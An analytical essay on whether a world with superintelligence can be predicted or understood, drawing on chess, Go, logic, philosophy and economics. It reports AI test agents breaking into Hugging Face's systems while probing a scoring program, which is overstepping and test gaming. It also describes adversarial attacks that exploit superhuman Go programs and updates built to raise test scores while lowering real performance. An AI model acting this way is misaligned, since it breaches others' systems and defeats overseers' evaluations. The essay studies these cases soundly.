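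Being unsure of an agent's next action but confident of the outcome is called *Vingean uncertainty*. Arbital uses a hypothetical chess opponent called RandomBlue to show how this is possible, even though the actions together produce the outcome. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, someone assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if the person knows nothing about chess. If there are 20 legal moves, for example, they can give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. In any given position, the person has exactly the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but would expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

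A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose it has ten critical positions, each with two moves that look equally good to the observer, although one of them loses. The observer gives each move a probability of one half for both opponents. Deep Blue can tell which move loses, so it gets through all ten positions, while RandomBlue does so about once in a thousand games (1 in 1,024, or one half to the tenth power). Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on facts about the position that the observer can't see. An observer with unlimited computing power would see those facts, so the two moves wouldn't look equally good.

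Therefore, when Deep Blue makes a move that seemed very unlikely, it has probably found a better move than the one the observer thought best, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. But if RandomBlue makes the same move, the random draw probably landed on a bad one.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that none of this is remarkable. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat adjusts the heating to keep the temperature steady. The commenter seems to be right, and it helps the case for planning that the phenomenon is so ordinary. But the prediction is only as reliable as the agent's control over its circumstances. If the heater is small and somebody leaves the windows open in January, the room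 gets cold.

Predicting the outcome also requires one side to be much stronger. When the rating difference *D* is zero, the Elo formula gives each player an expected score of 0.5. Someone who watches two equally strong superhuman programs play each other can't predict the moves or the winner. The same would apply to a future with several superintelligences of similar ability and conflicting aims.

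### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

The Elo formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength against everyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked well only when KataGo played without searching ahead, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule. They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It learned to get KataGo to form a large loop of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then capture the whole loop, a danger KataGo didn't detect in time. This adversary won more than 97 per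 cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it still lost 72 per cent of games.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it and professionals would easily do so. No set of ratings can represent this cycle. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97 per cent score against KataGo puts it about 600 points above KataGo, but its results against people put it below an ordinary club player.

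The adversary got around Vinge's Principle by using KataGo's own neural network to predict its replies. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary what they call gray-box access, which let it feed any position to the network and see the output, but not inspect the network's internals. One version simulated KataGo's entire search and so predicted its moves perfectly, but this took much more computation. The attack doesn't always need a copy of the opponent. The adversary also won some games against other Go programs it had never trained on, and human experts who learned the method could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

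KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The table's last column gives a new adversary's win rate when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defense | Result against earlier attacks | New adversary's win rate |
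|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-written examples of the loop trick | Never lost to the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had trained against | 42% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, with less search | 78% |

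The defenses made attacks harder. One adversary won 81 per cent of its games against the program from the nine rounds when it examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes few resources. But the defenses did not generalize. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the loop trick, which look so similar to people that a person could defend against all of them about equally easily. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go because it ought to be an easy case. The programs are vastly superhuman, an attacker can make only legal moves, and people can teach novices how to avoid the trap.

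KataGo's overwhelming record came against opponents who were trying to play good Go. That record supported the correct prediction that KataGo would beat the next such opponent, but not the prediction that it would beat every possible strategy, including those a search had selected because KataGo handled them badly. Vingean confidence is therefore reasonable under conditions like those in the record and much less justified outside them.

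This is only partly encouraging for someone preparing for superintelligence. A weaker party can defeat a much stronger one, but the researchers had a copy of their opponent to practice on, a huge number of games they could lose without serious consequences, and an opponent that learned nothing in the meantime. Humans facing a superintelligence might have none of these advantages. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still looking for an exploit. Hidden weaknesses could also harm bystanders, because an AI system that runs something important might meet a situation it handles as badly as KataGo handles loops, even when nobody is attacking it.

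### When the goal is unknown

Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. That confidence rests on believing that the friend who is driving wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. In chess, the rules define the players' goal, but with a superintelligence, the goal may be the main thing in doubt.

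The effect on prediction is easy to calculate. The probability of a result is the sum, over the goals the agent might have, of the probability of each goal times the probability of the result given that goal:

P(result) = Σ P(goal) × P(result | goal)

If a forecaster knows the agent's goal and the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the desired result has a probability of 0.99. If the agent could have any of ten equally likely goals, each calling for a different result, each result has a probability of about 0.1, and making the agent more capable barely changes that.

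The sum also shows two ways to recover some confidence. One is to look for results that are likely under most of the goals. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, an engineer could guess that it was built to move electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. The idea that very different goals call for similar means is called instrumental convergence. The other way is to shorten the list of goals. Bostrom suggested in his 1998 comment on Vinge that the creators of the first superintelligence will be able to influence its values, so a fairly small number of plausible values might cover most of the possibilities.

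One can also try to infer the goal from behavior. If an agent's past actions all led to results that fit one short description, that description may be its goal. But several goals can fit the same record. A friend who has always driven someone to the airport may want to help, or may work there and be going anyway, and only a request on his day off would show which.

Even people who set an AI system its task can be unsure what it is trying to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might have guessed. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people*, a blog post, quotes this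 finding and OpenAI's description of the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Broadly, the agents were trying to do well on the test, as expected. But knowing that would have been little help in predicting an attack on another company, which is what somebody planning security needed to predict.

The real world also allows actions that an observer wouldn't recognize as solutions. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the eleventh century a drawing of an air conditioner. They might think of cooling a house with river water, but they lack the physics to see why the device would work. Yet if they trusted the builder's skill and knew that he wanted a cool house, they could correctly predict that the house would be cool. They would have much more trouble predicting side effects, such as what refrigerants do to the atmosphere. Knowing an agent's goal helps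 to predict the outcomes it is aiming at, but helps much less with outcomes it doesn't care about.

### Approving a smarter successor

Without a long record of an agent's behavior or certainty about its goal, one might still gain confidence in it from knowing how it works. People who build an AI system face the problem of gaining such confidence, and so does a system that builds a better one. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) uses its title as the name for reliable reasoning about successors more intelligent than the reasoner.

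People usually evaluate a plan by working out what would happen at each step. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why this fails when the plan involves an agent smarter than the planner. If an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor wouldn't be smarter. They think existing methods could verify that a narrower system, such as a military drone, obeys its rules of engagement, but could not verify the behavior of an artificial general that has to run an entire war and can invent strategies.

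The alternative is to prove a statement of the form "whatever the successor does, it will satisfy this condition". The programmer who knew that a chess program would never make an illegal move had a guarantee of this kind. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a design that extends it to the quality of decisions. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests another action and must attach a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent acts on the suggestion, and otherwise it takes the default action. Nobody needs to know in advance what the clever component will suggest. As long as everything provable in the agent's logical system is true and the agent's description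 of the world is right, the agent will do at least as well in expectation as the default.

Such an agent runs into a problem when it considers replacing itself with a smarter successor of the same design. It could try to reason that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the system proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good. Its human designers used the second step when they decided to trust the original agent. The agent itself can't use it, because the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a logical system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only if it can already prove X.

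The reason is related to the liar paradox. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if this system proves L, then X is true". If the system proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and from the two it could derive X. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of X. Suppose the system also assumes that if it proves X, then X is true. It can then conclude that if it proves L, X is true, which is L itself. The system has therefore proved L, and X follows.

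This works for any X, including "0 = 1", so a system that trusts all of its own proofs can prove anything. A consistent system therefore can't trust all of its own proofs, and an agent that relies on one can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite of itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the difficulty in terms of delegation, where the first agent has to endorse every judgment the second might ever make, even though it can't endorse all of its own.

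Too much trust also causes a failure that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone later will, and the button gets pressed either way. Every future self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

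One partial solution is for the agent to start with a system that assumes the soundness of a slightly weaker one, which assumes the soundness of a weaker one still, and so on down to ordinary mathematics. If there are seven steps, the agent can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. A better result covers a restricted class of statements, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*", for every *t*. There is an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is sound for these statements, so the agent can approve successors indefinitely.

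Critics question whether any of this applies to real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A proof about the outside world also has to start from assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code. They also report that using probabilities instead of proofs led to almost the same button problem, which is some evidence that the difficulty lies in self-trust rather than in logic. But today's AI systems consist largely of learned numbers that nobody knows how to prove much about, so solving the Löbian obstacle wouldn't by itself let anyone approve one of them.

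In practice, developers test a new version and adopt it if it scores well. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this approach is limited too. No automatic gate that always reaches a decision about a proposed update can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Someone could write an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate's decision about it would be wrong either way. A gate that measures performance on a limited test, over a limited number of proposals, can be reliable, but only about the test score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true performance.

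The theorem doesn't rule out a gate that never accepts a bad update but sometimes rejects a good one. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes something along these lines, a self-modifying system in which every modification needs a proof. The proof might only have to show that the new version keeps certain limits, a much weaker condition than being an improvement. That is also closer to what people would want to know before allowing a system to improve itself beyond their understanding. Such a gate would reject some real improvements, so developers in a race would have a reason to loosen it.

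## Whether a future can be beyond human understanding

People who call the post-singularity world "unknowable" often fail to distinguish between being unable to predict it, being unable to understand it, and being unable to judge whether it is good. Someone who could never have foreseen an idea may understand it as soon as another person explains it, yet still not know whether to welcome it. These problems have different causes and disrupt planning to different degrees.

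### Predicting an idea

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict new ideas. It appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable. Popper observed that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and argued that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

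The argument depends mainly on its second step. If scientists could work out the content of a future theory today, they would already have the theory, and it would no longer be a future one. Popper thought that no predictor, human or machine, could know its own future results before reaching them.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, a hub and some spokes, then realizes that the prediction has failed, because describing the wheel was already inventing it.

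This applies only to the content of an idea. A forecaster can also identify an idea by the question it will answer or the job it will do. Since 1859, mathematicians have been able to say precisely what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers would establish, without knowing how the proof would go. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that would have been enough reason to start widening the paths. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

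Popper's argument also isn't specific to superintelligence. It applies to a society of equals, and would apply to a superintelligence trying to predict its own next theory. Vinge's Principle, by contrast, concerns the exact moves of a smarter agent, so it requires the agent to be more capable than the predictor.

Planning can be useful even when planners cannot predict future ideas. When London began building its great sewers in 1859, many of the people responsible blamed cholera on bad air. They could not have predicted the germ theory of disease, but the sewers still protected Londoners from cholera because they carried the contaminated water away.

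A singularity could still make the problem worse by increasing the number of new ideas that arise during a plan. If superhuman researchers did a century's worth of science in five years, a five-year plan would face as many unforeseen ideas as a hundred-year plan does now, and few people would put much trust in the details of a hundred-year plan. But this is weak unpredictability, which differs only in degree from what planners have always faced.

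### The case for incomprehension

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected posthuman minds to differ in kind from human ones, and he compared humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. He also doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. If human minds have similar limits, explaining a posthuman idea to people would be useless.

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and people may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn proposed that humans are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. This property would not be supernatural, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

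McGinn chose consciousness because people know their experiences only through introspection and their brains only through the senses, and he argued that neither source could supply a concept that connects the two. Anyone who extends his idea to the post-singularity world needs a similar reason for each thing they consider closed to human understanding, and the goldfish comparison doesn't provide one.

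Even where something really is beyond human understanding, people may still be able to make useful predictions about it. Anaesthetists have no accepted theory of how brains produce consciousness, but they can predict very reliably that a given dose of a drug will remove it and that the patient will wake up afterwards.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the British philosopher David Roden defines posthumans as technological descendants of humanity that have broken away from human society and can pursue their own ends. He argues that philosophers know no general truths about minds that would settle in advance what such beings could be like. The only way to find out may therefore be to make posthumans or become posthuman.

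Roden's posthumans, unlike Vinge's, could eventually be understood, but planners might gain that understanding only after making the decisions that required it. How serious this problem is depends on whether posthumans would appear all at once or through intermediate stages that people could study. Roden's argument doesn't settle that, since it concerns what people can know by reasoning in advance, not what they could learn along the way.

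### The case for universal understanding

Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison puts all minds on a single scale and assumes that each can understand only those near its own level. In 1998 he claimed that people could understand higher minds in outline because people, unlike goldfish, have general language and abstract thought. He added that humanity isn't limited to what one person can understand, because groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

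Damien Sullivan, another participant in that exchange, compared minds to computers. A new computer has far more speed and memory than an old one, but the old one can run the same programs given enough time and storage. A wristwatch differs from a computer in kind, because no amount of time would let it run those programs. Sullivan saw no reason to believe that superhuman minds would differ from human minds in the way computers differ from watches, though he conceded that he might never know if he was wrong.

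In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, only speed and memory limit them, and they can use machines to extend both.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. Given enough paper and time, a clerk with a rulebook could carry out by hand every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980 to argue that following such a program isn't enough to understand Chinese. If Searle is right, people could simulate a superhuman mind step by step without understanding its thoughts. Deutsch can reply that explaining is a separate ability, which people have in full or not at all. But he accepts that nobody yet knows how people create explanations, so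 that reply remains a conjecture.

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) what evidence could show that a creature thinks in concepts nobody can translate. He argued that observers have reason to treat a creature's sounds as language only if they can interpret some of them as expressing beliefs about a world they share with it. Davidson concluded that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense, and that people can recognize a partial failure of translation only when most of the translation succeeds.

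Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine, and so can't understand general relativity. If they were the only people, they could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no thoughts lay beyond their reach, and they would be wrong. This seems a good objection to the claim that humans can understand everything. It gives less support to the goldfish comparison, because a nine-year-old who can't follow an adult's physics may know quite well what the adult wants and whether the adult keeps promises.

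### Enough time and memory

Even if Sullivan and Deutsch are right that everything is understandable given enough time and memory, that may be little help to someone who has to decide this year. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a question about coloring whole numbers with two colors. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Its individual steps are elementary, and by Deutsch's standard nothing in it is beyond human understanding, but a person who read 20 characters a second without sleeping would need more than 300,000 years to finish it.

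For anyone with a deadline, a mind too slow to grasp an idea is in much the same position as a mind closed to it. But no teacher can get across an idea that humans are closed to, whereas if humans are only slow, someone who already understands the idea may find a short route to it that people can follow in time. Experiments can test whether people learn from machines that are better than they are.

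### Learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many correspondences between its internal workings and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

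AlphaZero chooses moves by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. The researchers compared the numbers inside the network along the line of play that AlphaZero rated best with those along lines it rated lower. They looked for a weighted combination of as few of these numbers as possible that scored at least as high at each step of the top-rated line as on the others. They counted each such combination as a concept.

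This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in the relevant positions, training it on some examples and testing it on others. The requirement that the earlier version rarely choose the same move eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters. Many of the rejected ones were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

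The human students were four grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

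| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king just enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

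The experiment had only four participants, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call the result a proof of concept in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a general hint that the puzzles called for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who look for such moves professionally. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another.

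The study is evidence against the view that people could never learn what a superhuman mind knows, since grandmasters apparently learned something from a few examples of AlphaZero's play. But the researchers selected concepts that a weaker player could learn, and the students were among the best in the world at a game that humans invented. Their understanding was also limited. They seem to have learned to recognize when a concept applies, but nobody could say exactly what the concept was, and the researchers warned that their own descriptions might be incomplete.

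### Proofs that people can check but may not understand

People can use some results before anyone has learned why they are true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that a result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

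Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. If a proof passes and the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, they can rely on the theorem even if none of them knows why it is true. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, and notes that a successful check does not show that a result is new or important.

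For now, the other proofs depend on human readers to check them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

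One claimed result is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Zvi quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who explains that it lowers the exponent in the best known upper bound on the work required from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width of large tables multiplied the work by about 5.2 under the old bound and multiplies it by about 4.8 under the new one. A computer scientist can understand this claim in a minute and start thinking about its consequences without reading the proof.

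Understanding the proofs will take longer. The release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Some mathematicians reacted angrily. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that one association asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and urged a return to science centred on human understanding.

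It is too early to say whether experts will be able to explain all of these proofs, since they have barely had time to read them. The release does show that people can sometimes rely on a conclusion they haven't understood, if the question is precise and they trust the checker. Someone planning for a singularity could use checked proofs to show, for example, that a program never exceeds certain permissions. But nobody can express in Lean the claim that an arrangement will be good for our grandchildren.

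OpenAI's release is also an easier case than the one Vinge had in mind, because people already cared about the problems the model was solving. If a future AI proved theorems about objects that no human had defined, mathematicians might verify every step and still not see why anyone would care about the results.

### Valuing an unfamiliar life

In the 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that human values might fail in a similar way. Existing notions of good and evil assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly, so they might not make sense for beings that can copy and merge parts of themselves. In 1998, Vinge recalled speculating that after a singularity, people might achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure. He granted that some clear goals would remain out of reach, but he had also asked what people would do after achieving the rest, a question that more technical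 power doesn't answer.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit is a minor example. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what someone fundamentally cares about. Paul argued that some experiences, including having a first child, can be both.

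She imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire and whose friends have all done it. They tell her that it's wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. This person can't work out how much she would value that life, because she has never experienced anything similar. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question either, since becoming vampires may have changed their standards. In the expected-utility formula, she may have all the probabilities but lack a utility for one outcome.

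Vinge described a similar problem with immortality. He could imagine living for a thousand years or even ten thousand, but thought that to live for a million he would have to become something much greater than himself. He welcomed the prospect but said it was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past".

Paul's problem affects outcomes whose value depends on what they are like to experience, but it has much less effect on predictions about behavior. Bostrom observed in 1998 that people may be unable to imagine how the greatest possible bliss would feel and still correctly predict a good deal about beings who pursue it. People also do not need to have lived through a famine to know that causing one would be bad.

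Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replied that people can treat their own future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. They assign a credence to each way they might come to value an outcome, then take the average:

EU(act) = Σ P(u | act) × u(outcome)

Here *u* is one of the utility functions the person might have after the act. For brevity, the formula gives each act only one outcome. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that, as a parent, she would value her life at 80, and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at 30. The expected utility of having a child is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. If she would value a life without children at 60, she should have a child. She can work this out without knowing what parenthood feels like, because she only needs credences, which she can base on the experience of people who resemble her.

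The calculation uses the values she would have as a parent, but her present values may differ. Suppose she now values life as a parent at only 40. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposed giving weights to a person's past, present and future values, as one might combine the preferences of a group. Leaving the past aside, if her present values get weight *w*, having a child scores 40*w* + 65(1 − *w*). This exceeds 60 only if *w* is less than one fifth. The decision therefore depends on how much weight she gives the values of a self who doesn't exist yet, and on the assumption that both selves' numbers are on the same scale.

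Pettigrew's method lets people choose without knowing what a new life would be like, so Paul's problem doesn't make such choices arbitrary in general. The method works less well for a singularity. A prospective parent can consult millions of people who have had children, but nobody has lived in a post-singularity world. Credences about how people would value that life have to rest on looser comparisons, so the ranges will be wide.

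The inhabitants' approval also isn't enough to judge that world by. If a machine could reshape people's values, it could make them content with anything it did to them, and their approval would be no more informative than the vampires'. Anyone preparing for such a world has to decide which changes in values deserve respect, such as those people reach through argument and experience, and which are a form of damage. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that question, but people can start working on it without knowing what a superintelligence will think.

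## What can be inferred about a world after superintelligence

Some arguments about the post-singularity world don't depend on understanding a superintelligence's reasoning. They start from physical and mathematical limits, competition, the values of the people who build the first superintelligence, or means that are useful for almost any goal. Each relies on premises that might be false, and none provides a detailed picture, but planners often don't need one.

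### Limits and possibilities

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who later co-wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing, argued in the 1998 exchange on Vinge's ideas that people can make useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman AI, at the very least by ruling things out. For example, special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible. People can also still find new limits in old theories. In 1982, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

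Nielsen's mathematical example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently. The same is widely believed of quantum computers but has not been proved, although Nielsen thought the proof covered them too.

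The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. If relativity is right, a superintelligence that had spread across it would need at least 200,000 years to send a message from one edge to the other and get a reply. Its parts would therefore have to make most of their decisions separately, however clever they were.

Relativity could turn out to be wrong, but new physical theories have usually kept the well-tested results of the old ones. A more common problem is that a limit blocks one way of getting a result and leaves another open. Unknown quantum states can't be copied perfectly, and quantum cryptography relies on this to protect secret keys from eavesdroppers. In 2010, researchers extracted the keys from commercial systems by shining bright light into the detectors to control what they registered. The attack broke no law of physics and worked because the detectors didn't behave as the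 security proof assumed.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, developed a method for the opposite question of what is at least possible. In *exploratory engineering*, someone designs a machine that nobody can build yet and uses known physics, with generous safety margins, to show that it would work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar for spaceflight in 1903. A rocket's gain in speed is

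Δv = v_e × ln(m_full / m_empty)

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust and the masses are those of the rocket with and without its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The full rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops parts of itself on the way. Tsiolkovsky's readers could conclude that chemical fuel was good enough for orbit. They could not have learned from the equation that the Soviet Union would get there in 1957, or why it would want to.

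The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, provides a similar lower bound for minds. A superintelligence that matched this efficiency could run 50 million human-level minds on the output of a one-gigawatt power station. This assumes it can find a design as good as evolution's, which seems likely but doesn't follow from physics. People may disagree even about what is possible when the physics is complicated. The chemist Richard Smalley, for example, argued that the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed could never work. Nobody can infer from either kind of bound what a superintelligence will choose to do with its abilities.

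### Competition

Economists can often predict prices without knowing what any buyer or seller is thinking. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to a future in which the first human-level AI consists of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

Suppose an em (an emulated human brain) can earn $10 an hour and the hardware to run it costs $1 an hour. Anyone can then profit by running another copy. Each new copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down, and copying remains profitable until the wage falls to about $1. So if copying is cheap and unrestricted and the market is competitive, wages fall to the cost of running a worker. Humans can't live on $1 an hour, so they can no longer support themselves by working. Hanson expected the em economy to double in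 size every month or so, which might make people who own shares or land very rich.

Hal Finney suggested in 1998 that Hanson's arguments from selection might be an example of the simple conclusions humans could draw about posthumans. The arguments lead to a prediction about something people care about, and they require no insight into superhuman thought.

The prediction fails if somebody restricts copying. A government could cap the number of ems, or a single company could own them all and keep the price of their labor high. Bostrom made the same qualification in his 1998 comment. He expected economic rationality to make some behavior predictable if several independent agents competed, but he suspected there might be only one.

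Hanson also assumed that emulations would come before other kinds of human-level AI. So far, companies have made progress by training neural networks on data, not by scanning brains. The wage argument still holds, because it applies to any AI worker that is cheap to copy. Much of the book's detail about how ems would live doesn't carry over to other kinds of AI, because Hanson derived it by applying existing social science to minds that are psychologically human. In one of the 1998 posts that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge remarked that uploading people in this way gives only "weak superhumanity" in its most conservative form, since it speeds people up without making them greater within themselves. Hanson could describe the em world in such detail partly because ems are more like humans than any other superhumans that have been proposed.

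### The makers' values

Bostrom's 1998 comment also contains the *track hypothesis*, which compares the possible courses of history to tracks that each lead to their own end state. He assumed that the creators of the first superintelligence will be able to choose its values, that it will keep the most fundamental ones, and that its technology will let it reshape the world to fit them. The world should then move toward a state that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favor. A forecaster would therefore study the people likely to be influential when the first superintelligence appears, rather than the superintelligence itself.

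For example, if the value that prevails is maximizing pleasure, the superintelligence will gradually turn the matter within its reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that it might be difficult to calculate what that would be.

The hypothesis fails if the makers don't give the superintelligence the values they intended. Bostrom mentioned this possibility but thought it would take a serious mistake. With simpler systems, such mistakes are easy to make. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. If a superintelligence picked up its goals like this, the world's course would still be set, but nobody could predict it by studying the makers.

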